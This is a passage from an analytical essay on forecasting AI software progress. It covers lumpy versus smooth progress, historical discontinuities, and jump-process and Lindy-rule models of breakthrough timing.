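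Newer models have exceeded the simple sigmoid's ceiling, which is twice its height at the inflection point, or roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released ten weeks before the preprint, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, although the interval ran from 109 to 1,225. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. The two-part model's forecast was also too low. Until July 2026 it gave about the same forecasts as METR's original trend, which doubles every seven months and would have implied a horizon of only about four hours in March.

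### How far off would a smooth forecast have been?

If a forecaster had fitted a straight line to capabilities index scores from before September 2024, the best score it predicted for June 2026 would depend a lot on which earlier models were included. The actual record in June 2026 was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5.

| Models used for the line | Points a year | Forecast for June 2026 | Shortfall | Year the line reaches 162.5 |
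|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five record-setters, March 2023 to June 2024 | 2.3 | 133 | 29 | 2039 |
| Non-reasoning record-setters, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 144 | 19 | 2029 |
| Nine record-setters, December 2021 to May 2024 | 8.3 | 147 | 15 | 2028 |

The middle row extends Epoch AI's own line, which uses models released after o1 and so isn't a strict test. The other rows are least-squares fits to Epoch's published scores. The first predicts so little progress because GPT-4 came out at the start of that period and no model clearly beat it for about a year. The third uses the older dataset behind *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, in which scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

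Every version would have missed badly, and an accelerating curve wouldn't reliably have fixed this. In the data going back to December 2021, progress was if anything slowing, so the best-fitting accelerating curve would have been close to a straight line. Progress across the five record-setting models from March 2023 to June 2024 sped up sharply towards the end, and a quadratic fitted to them predicts about 190 for June 2026. That is too high by about as much as the straight line through the same models is too low. A more cautious forecast would have allowed for a change in the growth rate without fixing its size in advance, as in a regime-switching model, where the rate can shift at random times.

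The first reasoning models weren't an obvious surprise. O1-mini scored 136.6, inside the old trend's 90 percent prediction interval, which ended at about 137.7. The full o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, above the upper limit of 139.2 for that date. A careful forecaster would have had reason to doubt the old trend within about three months of the first reasoning models' release.

Recovering from the mistake was fairly easy. By mid-April 2025, four reasoning models (o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) had set records on the index. A straight line through those four rises 15.6 points a year and predicts 164.5 for June 2026, only 2 points too high. That accuracy is partly luck, because a slope estimated from four data points is very uncertain, and the forecaster had to discard all data from before September 2024. Smooth extrapolation did badly across the break and well on either side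 of it, so its reliability over ten years depends mostly on how many such breaks occur.

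## How often large jumps happen

The record of software efficiency is too short to show how often breaks like the one in 2024 occur. Estimates rely instead on a statistical argument about adding up many small steps, and on counts of jumps in other technologies, computer science and older AI benchmarks.

### Why many small steps make a smooth line

Gains multiply, so their logarithms add. Suppose a year's progress consists of n independent innovations, and the logarithm of each one's gain has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The year's total has mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n, so its relative spread is

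σ√n/(nμ) = (σ/μ)/√n

Four times as many innovations halve the relative spread.

Suppose efficiency in a field grows about 4x a year and individual innovations vary widely in size, with σ equal to μ. If four innovations a year produce that growth, each is worth about 1.4x on average, and annual growth within one standard deviation of the mean ranges from 2x to 8x. If a hundred innovations worth about 1.4 percent each produce it, the range is only 3.5x to 4.6x, which would look like a smooth line on a chart.

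One dominant step undoes this smoothing. If the field with a hundred small innovations also has a one-in-ten chance each year of finding a 10x breakthrough, its average logarithmic gain rises by only a sixth, but the standard deviation rises fivefold, and the breakthrough accounts for 96 percent of the variance. Dividing the ordinary progress into a thousand innovations would therefore barely reduce the variance.

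The argument also holds only if the innovations are independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because laboratories share ideas and depend on the same supply of chips, a hundred innovations have a relative spread of 33 percent instead of 10 percent. Adding more innovations then can't reduce the spread below about 32 percent.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies on a version of this argument. AI research has billions of dollars and thousands of researchers, spread across many separate subproblems. Some solutions can substitute for one another, and total progress is then a sum of partly independent contributions. Others complement one another, so solving one subproblem leaves the rest as bottlenecks. For example, if one stage of training uses half the compute, a discovery that cuts that stage's compute to zero only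 doubles overall efficiency.

DeepMind makes an exception for paradigm shifts, which could bring new subproblems and a different rate of progress. It also accepts that a radically different training method within the current paradigm could outperform the old one by a sudden jump, though it considers this unlikely. Its example of a method with its own scaling law is the Transformer, which replaced the LSTM. This is a large exception for forecasters, because Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers produced 72 percent of the gain they could account for.

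Slow adoption also smooths progress, though much more for the average model than for the best one. If laboratories take up a 10x method at an even pace over five years, average efficiency appears to grow by an extra factor of 1.6 a year, but the best model still jumps as soon as the first laboratory uses the method. Big ideas may also need many small ones before they work well, which would spread out even the first laboratory's gains.

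### When S-curves add up to a straight line

Ge and colleagues proved that S-curves can combine into steady exponential growth if each technology takes off as the previous one levels off. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander describes the airspeed record as a series of three or four such technologies, including propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the same blog, he imagines the technology industry's profits growing steadily in the same way, first from personal computers, then from smartphones and online retail.

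The more the S-curves overlap, the straighter the combined curve looks. Suppose a new technology arrives every eight years and each adds the same gain in log performance, following a logistic curve. If each takes eight years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its gain, the combined growth rate stays within about 20 percent of its average. If each takes four years, the rate swings between a fifth of its average and more than twice that average. If no replacement arrives, growth stops. The last generation of aircraft in Alexander's example, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, and the record still stands.

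A straight trend is therefore poor evidence that progress came from many small steps.

### Hanson's evidence and Yudkowsky's reply

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued with Yudkowsky about lumpiness since 2008. Hanson cares about it because a team that made an unusually large breakthrough could get far ahead of everyone else. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he cites research that found most of the value of innovation in many small improvements, with an occasional large one. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, he gives the example of locomotives. The record for the best locomotive doesn't rise perfectly smoothly, but its biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement.

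Hanson also proposes using citations to test whether progress in AI is lumpier than in other fields. If more important papers collect more citations, a field with lumpier progress should have more unequal citation counts. In most disciplines, the distribution has the same shape once researchers divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. He expects recent machine learning to have that shape too.

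This is evidence that AI isn't unusually lumpy, but every field could be equally lumpy. Citations also measure attention, and a convenient tool may be cited more than a deeper discovery. Hanson acknowledges that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its contribution, in which case lumpy and smooth fields would have identical citation curves. He thinks this is unlikely and would want to see evidence for it.

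Yudkowsky replied by citing AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that used no human knowledge of Go and still played better than its predecessors. He stressed how quickly it had improved without being able to redesign itself. Hanson answered that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, although two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. He later conceded that AlphaGo was a lump, but one in line with the previous seventy years of computer innovation.

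The earthquake comparison works because seismologists have long records. AI has few comparable events, so a single large one can reasonably change an estimate of how often they happen. A commenter on Hanson's post used the first nuclear bomb to raise a different problem. Many small improvements each added nothing to the maximum explosive yield, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Progress that would show an enormous jump in yield would therefore look smooth if measured by the number of innovations.

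### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) is a broad search for such jumps in performance. Its researchers extrapolated each trend and measured how many years early a new record came. For example, if a metric had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a discontinuity moderate if it exceeded ten years, large if it exceeded 100, and robust if they judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

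*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, but many came from trends too noisy to extrapolate reliably. Only ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and a 1987 superconductor. About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large jumps. They occurred on average once per thousand years of a trend, yet accounted for 14 percent of all progress.

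These figures are closer to an upper bound than an average, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The results also depend heavily on the metric:

- The first transatlantic telegraph cable put short messages about 2,000 years ahead of the trend. It was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have travelled faster by ship.
- Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in cost-effectiveness.
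- The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that fitted the earlier ships better.

Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump of ten years or more. Ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest and drew many researchers into deep learning, was only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend covered just two years.

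A ten-year threshold is very demanding in a field as fast-moving as AI. The table converts gains in software efficiency into years of earlier progress, using three growth rates. The first is roughly the rate Gundlach and colleagues found without the Transformer, the second is Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, and the third is Anson Ho's best guess for all training. The 352x figure is the Transformer's estimated gain at 2023 budgets, treated as if it arrived all at once.

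| Earlier growth in efficiency | A 10x gain equals | A 352x gain equals | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x a year | 13 years | 32 years | 6x |
| 2.7x a year | 2.3 years | 5.9 years | 21,000x |
| 10x a year | 1 year | 2.5 years | 10 billion x |

At current rates of progress, a field could find a 10x breakthrough every few years, and none would count as a jump by AI Impacts' ten-year standard. The absence of ten-year discontinuities is good evidence against the most extreme forecasts of sudden progress, but weak evidence about the smaller jumps that would make a three-year forecast wrong.

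Changes in growth rate may be more relevant. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The airspeed record, for example, contains only one discontinuity of more than ten years' progress, from the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956, but growth then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, as happened on the Epoch Capabilities Index after the first reasoning models.

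### Algorithms and benchmarks

Evidence from computer science is closer to the software term. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each family solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case complexity, so that the number of steps grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger. A change from n² steps to n log n counted, but halving the steps at every size did not.

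Just under half of the families had little or no improvement, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. Most of these large gains came from replacing algorithms whose number of steps grew exponentially with ones whose number of steps grew much more slowly. Finding the best layout for a binary search tree, a structure for looking up data, once took exponential time. Two discoveries in 1971 reduced this first to n³ and then to n log n. Sherry and Thompson conclude that algorithms make "large, but infrequent improvements", in contrast to the smooth progress of hardware.

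However, their method makes jumps almost inevitable. It records an average of only 1.44 improvements per family after the first algorithm, which is too few to average out, and it doesn't count the small gains between them. Some recorded jumps also have no practical effect. As far as Sherry and Thompson know, no one has ever made a working implementation of the fastest known methods for multiplying matrices, because they are faster only on impractically large problems.

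The size of the jumps depends on scale, as it may for the Transformer. The median algorithm family improved by 6 percent a year at a thousand data points and by 28 percent a year at a billion. For nearest-neighbour search, the total gain was 15-fold at a hundred points and about 4-million-fold at a hundred million.

Performance measures show smoother progress. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found mostly incremental improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. The areas studied included chess, Go, physics simulation and the factoring of large numbers. Her measures include constant-factor gains and careful engineering, as does software efficiency as forecasters define it. Her result is therefore probably the better guide for a composite model, although six domains are a small sample.

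Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, estimated the spread of step sizes directly. They began with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because it provides long series of records. They then applied a similar model to AI benchmarks, using results up to November 2021:

log(s(R_t) − s(R_{t+1})) = α + β log t + ε

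R_t is the error rate of the t-th record, and s converts it into log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)). The left-hand side is the logarithm of the next improvement's size. Each benchmark has its own α, drawn from a common distribution, so the model can be fitted to hundreds of short series at once. The fitted β of −0.57 means that improvements shrink over time, with the tenth typically about a quarter as large as the first. The random term ε has a standard deviation of about 1, so the top of the 95 percent interval for the next improvement is about 54 times the bottom.

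Erdil and Sevilla conclude that at most about one in 50 improvements is ten times as large as recent ones. If a typical improvement lowers a benchmark's error rate from 20 percent to 18.5 percent, one of these rare improvements would lower it from 20 percent to 8.7 percent.

Most progress seems to come from ordinary steps, but rare large ones supply a substantial minority of it. With the fitted spread, about 1.6 percent of improvements are more than ten times the median size, and by my arithmetic they supply roughly a seventh of the total log-odds gain. In AI Impacts' data, the 1.4 percent of new records that were large, robust discontinuities supplied a similar share, 14 percent. The two thresholds are so different that this match may be a coincidence.

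The once-in-50 figure can't go directly into a composite model. It is a rate per record improvement, and record improvements may arrive several times a year or not at all. It also includes gains from more compute and data as well as better algorithms. Many large efficiency gains could have gone unrecorded because nobody tested them on a popular benchmark. The model behind the figure describes variation around a trend, so it leaves out breaks in the trend. In the speedrunning data, only a few of 25 series showed any break, and none clearly showed two. Those series had more than 50 records each, while the longest AI series had 14, so breaks in the AI series would have been very hard to find.

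### Do crowded, well-funded fields still jump?

Most of these counts come from fields with far less money and talent than AI has now. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this makes them a misleading guide, because if someone can build an impressive AI system this year, a well-funded rival could probably have built a slightly worse one last year. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the debate, he accepts that AlphaGo was a jump but attributes it to a lack of earlier interest in Go programs. He expects far fewer such cases with trillions of dollars invested in AI. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

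Yudkowsky thinks some inventions had no slightly worse predecessor. He argues that the Wright brothers didn't enlarge an earlier aeroplane that almost flew, and that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His favourite example is human evolution. Brains grew about as much between monkeys and chimpanzees as between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second change led to science and technology. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, whereas companies are selecting for useful AI and will take any easy improvement they find.

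AI Impacts' data give Christiano some support. Trends in the features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 discontinuities each on average, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Features were also more prone to jumps than measures of how well a technology did its main job. The Paris Gun, which fired shells 25 miles into the air in 1918 when the previous record was about one mile, was inaccurate and served mainly to frighten Parisians. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun earlier, but nobody had wanted one. Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as an open question, though, and nuclear weapons are hard to reconcile with Christiano's view. The Manhattan Project was very well funded and still produced the largest jump in explosive power on record. Perhaps the funding came too suddenly for anyone to make smaller improvements first.

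Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that the score did not indicate when a model would become useful, and that researchers had not foreseen what GPT-3 could do. Yudkowsky suspects that even after a catastrophe, someone might be able to point to trend lines that had stayed smooth. Christiano finds this evasive and offers to predict gradual change in any measure Yudkowsky names, including jobs and revenue.

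For composite models, Gwern's objection applies mainly to the threshold, because software efficiency can rise steadily even when the abilities it makes possible appear suddenly. But these abilities rarely appear all at once. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports a search for tasks on which models went from guessing to scores above 90 percent in one step of scaling. The search found only a few, and in both of the paper's examples, training compute rose about tenfold or more.

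Gwern also argues that a trend continues only if somebody finds the next S-curve, and this applies directly to the software term. The search methods behind the best Go programs had stagnated before AlphaGo, so further progress depended on a new idea, which a line through the ratings did not show. Money makes such a discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

How much each discovery matters depends partly on how many remain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, assumes for simplicity that the remaining breakthroughs are all about the same size. If there are two between today's systems and human-level AI, the last one covers half the distance, but if there are fifty, it covers 2 percent. The project tentatively counts three major paradigms in AI's history and perhaps thirty decent-sized breakthroughs. It also allows for a "missing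 gear", a last component without which the rest barely works. In that case, even a long series of small steps could end in a large jump.

Reasoning models are the best available test of Christiano's claim, because they appeared when the AI field was already crowded and well funded. Their initial jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index was small by historical standards, which fits his view, but the faster growth that followed caused most of the error in forecasts that extended the old trend. Competition may do more to shrink the initial jump from a discovery than to prevent the discovery from changing the pace of progress afterwards.

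## Adding breakthroughs to a forecast as random jumps

A forecaster who thinks large jumps happen occasionally can add them to the software term. The simplest way is a jump process, in which efficiency grows steadily and also rises by sudden steps at random times. This requires estimates of how often the jumps come and how large they are, which are much harder to get from the historical record than the average growth rate. In this section, a breakthrough is a single innovation with a compute-equivalent gain of at least 10x.

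### Steady growth plus jumps

Let A(t) be software efficiency after t years, relative to today. Then

ln A(t) = gt + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N(t)

Here g is the steady growth rate, N(t) is the number of breakthroughs so far, and each J is the natural logarithm of one breakthrough's gain. Breakthroughs arrive at an average rate of λ a year, and the chance of one in any short interval Δt is about λΔt, however long ago the last one came. The arrivals form a Poisson process, and the sum of the jumps is a compound Poisson process. *AI for AI* (2026), a paper on powering data centres, also uses a compound Poisson process to model new data centres that come online at uncertain times and add uncertain amounts of demand.

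If the logarithmic gains have mean m and standard deviation s, then after t years ln A has

mean = (g + λm)t

variance = λt(m² + s²)

The number of breakthroughs has a mean and a variance of λt, which is why m² appears in the forecast's variance. Even if every breakthrough were the same size (s = 0), the forecast would be uncertain because nobody knows how many will come. If all jumps are the same size, the forecast's variance equals their average contribution, λmt, multiplied by m. Replacing 10x breakthroughs with 100x ones that arrive half as often therefore leaves the average growth unchanged and doubles the variance.

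A forecaster who adds jumps also has to lower the steady rate, because the historical average already includes past jumps. Suppose efficiency grew 3x a year for thirteen years, a total gain of about 1.6 million times, and that this included two 30x breakthroughs. Together, the breakthroughs account for a factor of 900. The remaining factor of about 1,770 works out to a steady rate of 1.8x a year, which is the rate to use in the forecast. Someone who kept the 3x rate and added new breakthroughs at the old frequency would forecast about 5x a year.

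Removing the jumps from the data and refitting is safer than subtracting them from a published rate, because a jump in the middle of the record can raise the slope of a least-squares line by up to one and a half times the jump's true share of the growth.

### A worked example

Suppose the target is a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency. At a smooth 3x a year it takes ln 1,000/ln 3, or 6.3 years.

Now suppose steady growth is only 1.5x a year and every breakthrough is worth 30x. To keep the average logarithmic growth the same, λ must be (ln 3 − ln 1.5)/ln 30 = 0.204 per year, or one breakthrough every 4.9 years on average. The arrival date then depends on how many breakthroughs have occurred.

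| Breakthroughs so far | Gain left for steady growth | Earliest arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000x | 17.0 years |
| 1 | 33x | 8.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1x | 0.3 years |

For most of the first 8.6 years, efficiency reaches the target only if two breakthroughs have arrived. The chance of two or more in t years is 1 − e^(−λt)(1 + λt), which is 13 percent by year 3 and 37 percent by year 6.3, when the smooth model reaches the target. It passes 50 percent at 8.2 years, the median time to the target. If exactly one breakthrough has arrived by year 8.6, which has a 30 percent chance, steady growth reaches the target at that moment. If none has arrived by then, efficiency reaches the target when the first one does. In the remaining 3 percent of cases, no breakthrough has arrived by year 17, when steady growth alone reaches the target.

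Both versions have the same average growth, but the median in the jump model is nearly two years later. The mean is also later, at 7.3 years, because a breakthrough often carries efficiency well past 1,000x and the excess doesn't make the date any earlier. Across all outcomes, the geometric mean of the efficiency reached is about 3,200x.

The two models differ more over three years. The smooth model predicts a 27-fold gain. The jump model gives a gain of about 3.4x with no breakthrough (54 percent probability), about 100x with one (33 percent) and over 3,000x with more, so a gain near 27x is impossible in this version.

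"The same average" can mean the same average growth of efficiency or the same average growth of its logarithm. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the two. In the example, a forecaster who matched the average level of efficiency would get a λ of only 0.024, or one breakthrough every 42 years, and a median of 17 years. A few histories with several early breakthroughs would raise the average so much that the typical history would have to be slow. Published rates of algorithmic progress are slopes on logarithmic charts, so the average growth of the logarithm is the right one to match.

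The same average growth rate can produce very different waits for the first doubling in efficiency. Li and colleagues fix the average logarithmic growth at one doubling every 4.5 months. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average. If each improvement multiplies efficiency by ten, the average wait is almost 15 months, because efficiency doesn't change until the first improvement arrives. They also point out that what counts as one "idea" is a modelling choice. If a breakthrough consists of several stages, each with its own random wait, the total wait no longer follows the simple formula.

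### How little the record says about the rate

The value of λ in the example was an assumption. To estimate it, a forecaster might count the Transformer and the training of reasoning models as two breakthroughs in the thirteen years from 2013 to 2025. The Transformer's estimated gain ranges from 7.2x to 352x depending on the method, and the first reasoning models gained around 10x, so an average jump of 30x is not absurd.

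Two events give only a rough estimate of the breakthrough rate λ. A common choice for someone with no strong opinion about a Poisson rate is the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to λ^(−1/2). After S events in T years, it gives a gamma distribution for λ with shape S + ½ and rate T. With S = 2 and T = 13, the mean is 0.19 a year and the 90 percent interval runs from 0.04 to 0.43, or from one breakthrough every 23 years on average to one every 2.3 years. In the worked example, with steady growth held at 1.5x, the median arrival is 15.7 years away at the lowest rate in that interval and 3.9 years away at the highest.

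Averaging over the whole distribution raises the median from 8.2 to 8.6 years and leaves the chance of reaching the target by year 3 at 13 percent. The larger change is at the slow end, where the chance of having no breakthrough by year 17 rises from 3 percent to 12 percent because λ might be very low.

The choice of prior matters less than the wide interval suggests. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, start from the observation that Laplace's old rule for estimating the chance of an event gives different answers depending on whether one counts in months or years. They replace it with a prior proportional to 1/λ, which makes the choice of unit irrelevant. The chance of no event in the next t years is then

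(1 + t/T)^(−S)

They recommend adding one imaginary event to S so the formula works even when no events have occurred yet. If the record begins at the first known event, they don't count that event, because such a record was bound to include it.

With two breakthroughs in a fixed window of thirteen years, the chance of at least one more in the next three years is 34 percent without the imaginary event, 46 percent with it, and 40 percent under the Jeffreys prior. Starting the clock at the Transformer, nine years ago, gives 44 percent. Estimates vary similarly in Sevilla and Erdil's own example, where they put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in Chile over 7.5 years at 62 percent based on the last three such earthquakes and 56 percent based on the last fourteen.

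The count is the weaker part of the estimate. If the threshold is raised from 10x to 30x, only the Transformer still qualifies, and the interval for λ falls to between 0.01 and 0.30. Gundlach and colleagues also count two innovations, attributing most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, but the correction is worth less than 10x at the budgets they calculated. Borrowing a rate from other technologies hardly helps, since AI Impacts chose its trends partly because they looked likely to contain jumps.

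*International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes fundamental conceptual breakthroughs as rare and hard to predict, with too little data for past trends to be a good guide. The wide interval for λ, from 0.04 to 0.43, is consistent with that view. But leaving jumps out of the forecast amounts to setting λ to zero, which is a worse estimate than 0.19 if the two events count as breakthroughs at all.

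### When some jumps are enormous

Real breakthroughs differ in size. If J follows an exponential distribution, the gains themselves follow a Lomax distribution, which has a heavy tail, so a small share of them are enormous. Li and colleagues make this assumption because it makes their equations solvable.

If the average J stays at ln 30 and λ at 0.204, the variance doubles, because s now equals m. Half of all breakthroughs are worth less than about 11x, while 13 percent are worth more than 1,000x, enough to reach the target alone. The forecast changes less than one might expect. The median arrival is 8.0 years, and the chance of arrival by year 3 is still about 13 percent. The chance in the first year rises from 1.8 to 3.3 percent, because a single breakthrough can now be enough.

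Heavy tails are a bigger problem for estimating the model's inputs. Gains above 1,000x account for about 40 percent of the growth from jumps but arrive only once every 37 years on average, so a thirteen-year record has a 71 percent chance of containing none. A forecaster who estimated the average jump from such a record would probably set it too low and could not detect the error from the data.

The formulas stop working if the tails are heavier still. If the chance that J exceeds x falls off as x^(−a), the variance is infinite when a is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite too when a is 1 or less. Nobody can rule out tails this heavy from two events. In practice, a forecaster has to cap the size of a jump, and the forecast then depends partly on the cap. Even in the exponential version, the average gain is infinite, though the average logarithm is not, which is another reason to work in logarithms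 throughout.

### Jumps that keep paying, and jumps that pay late

A breakthrough that steepens the scaling curve keeps producing gains as compute grows. A model can represent this by having each breakthrough add an initial jump J and then r × ln(C/C₀), where C₀ is the compute budget when the breakthrough arrived, C is the current budget, and r is the extra steepness. The fitted curves for LSTMs and Transformers give an r of about 0.39. If compute grows 4.1x a year, the breakthrough multiplies every later year's growth by 1.7, or about 240x over a decade, which is more than the initial 30x jump. If compute grows only 1.5x a year, the gain over a decade is less than 5x.

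This also changes the steady term, g. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale dependence, part of g is the continuing return on old breakthroughs and should be tied to the forecast for compute. The forecaster shouldn't assume, however, that every future breakthrough will steepen the curve again. That assumption would make the expected gain grow with the square of time, and the experiments that found equal exponents across different designs give little reason to expect that.

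A new method may not help right away, because it may first need larger training runs, better-suited hardware or changes to existing software. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that if progress requires a major conceptual breakthrough, putting that breakthrough into use could take many years.

Suppose every breakthrough takes two years to have any effect. If laboratories have been making discoveries at a constant rate, the delay changes nothing on average, because breakthroughs from two years ago take effect today. The delay matters if a forecaster has good reason to think nothing is in preparation. In the worked example, the chance of reaching the target by year 3 then falls from 13 percent to 2 percent, while the median moves only to 8.6 years. Outsiders can't easily make that judgment, since laboratories don't publish everything they are working on.

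Past delays may not be a good guide to future ones either. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but Alexander argues that researchers spent most of that time scaling up, and that a lab willing to bet on a new method could now give it an enormous amount of compute almost at once. This is plausible for a method that runs well on existing chips.

### Changes of pace

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, reasoning models brought a modest jump followed by a much steeper trend. A sum of jumps fits this pattern poorly, and a regime-switching model, whose growth rate changes at random times, fits it better. Kokotajlo suggests a model of this kind, in which new paradigms have some chance each year of changing the slope.

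The two slopes fitted to the index, about 6 and 14 points a year, can serve as a slow and a fast regime that each last five years on average. The five-year figure is invented, because one observed switch is too little evidence to estimate how long regimes last. If the forecast starts in the fast regime, there is a 55 percent chance of no switch within three years, in which case the index rises 42 points. The average rise over all cases is 37 points. Over ten years the average rise is 110 points, while extending the current line gives 140.

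A jump leaves the forecast wrong by a fixed amount, while an unnoticed change of slope makes the error grow every year. Forecasters therefore gain more from regularly checking whether the slope has changed than from guessing when it will.

### Waiting for a required number of breakthroughs

Some forecasters have dropped the efficiency curve and modelled only the breakthroughs. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) studies how people would save in anticipation of transformative AI, so he needs a probability that it arrives in each year. He assumes that it requires n technical breakthroughs. Each month has some chance of producing one, and that chance is drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Since nobody knows how many breakthroughs are necessary, n is also random, within fixed limits. He cuts off the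 distribution of arrival times at 60 years and assigns the remaining probability to transformative AI never arriving.

In the constant-rate version, the average wait for n breakthroughs is n/λ, with a standard deviation of √n/λ. At λ = 0.204, one breakthrough takes 4.9 years on average, with an equally large standard deviation. Five take 24.5 years on average, with a standard deviation of 45 percent of that. Requiring more breakthroughs therefore makes the forecast date later but more precise relative to the length of the wait, provided the forecaster knows λ. In the standard form of Maresca's distribution, one draw sets the difficulty for every breakthrough in a simulated history, so uncertainty about λ doesn't average out as n grows.

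Maresca chose the model's parameters to produce a smooth curve matching existing forecasts by Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, so the model isn't independent evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Its appeal is that people can enter their own beliefs about how many breakthroughs remain and how hard they are. The simulated households learn only from the passing of time. If five years go by without transformative AI, they revise their forecast by the same amount whether researchers have made four of the breakthroughs or none. Maresca suggests letting households count breakthroughs as a later extension, which would be the most valuable one for forecasting.

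Others had tried versions of this earlier. The Median Group, a small research group, built an interactive model in which progress depends on accumulating insights, which are advances in understanding that improve AI without using more resources, according to *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*. The user guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and that guess largely determines the forecast date. In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson used semi-informative priors that treat AGI as one event. He bases the forecast only on the inputs to research and the fact that nobody has succeeded yet, without any view about the steps in between.

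Composite models with jump terms are harder to find. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, called potential discontinuous progress a particular challenge for modellers and mentioned proposals to handle it by adapting Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random inputs. The best-known models since then have kept a smooth software term. Li and colleagues model random jumps in software but stress that their numerical results are illustrations, not forecasts.

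### Alexander's Lindy rule

Alexander gets a probability without counting breakthroughs at all. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), he responds to people who think that language models can never become AGI and that AGI must therefore be far away. He grants them the new paradigm and asks how long it would take to arrive. Lindy's law says that something that has lasted for a given time will, as a rule, last about as long again. The Transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years. The distribution has a long tail, and the chance of an advance within t years is

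t/(t + 9)

This gives a 25 percent chance over three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25 percent chance of one within about five.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the rule follows from a jump process with a constant rate if the observer doesn't know the rate and considers all values up to some maximum equally likely. Each year without an event is evidence against high rates, so the expected wait grows even though the process hasn't changed. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives the same 25 percent when the record consists of one event nine years ago.

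Uncertainty about the rate of advances matters little over short periods but much more over long ones. With a known rate of one advance per nine years, the chance of an advance within three years is 28 percent. The chance of no advance in fifty years is 0.4 percent with that known rate, but 15 percent under Lindy's law. Ord notes that this long tail of possible waiting times lasts only if rates close to zero are possible. With thousands of well-funded people searching, a forecaster might reasonably rule those rates out, in which case the tail eventually fades.

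Lindy's law uses only the time since the last breakthrough, so its forecast depends heavily on which event counts as the last one. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. If that counts as equal to the Transformer, the last breakthrough was about two years ago, and the chance of another within three years is 60 percent. He evidently considers it smaller, but the capabilities index changed its slope at around that time, so its importance isn't settled. In his Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids, he recommends the law as a default for conditions of "true ignorance". A forecaster with two dated breakthroughs knows somewhat more than that, and the Jeffreys prior, which gives 40 percent, uses more of the record.

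The LessWrong post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* uses a base rate of one major conceptual breakthrough per ten years. One reader proposed adjusting this for the number of researcher hours, which were much lower in the 2010s. The unadjusted rate gives a 26 percent chance of at least one breakthrough in three years, and tripling the rate raises that to 59 percent. The adjustment overstates the chance if ideas get harder to find. Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers usually cancels that effect and keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Since AI research has grown unusually fast, he expects the next advance to come sooner than Lindy's law implies. The rate could rise further if AI systems do more of the research themselves.

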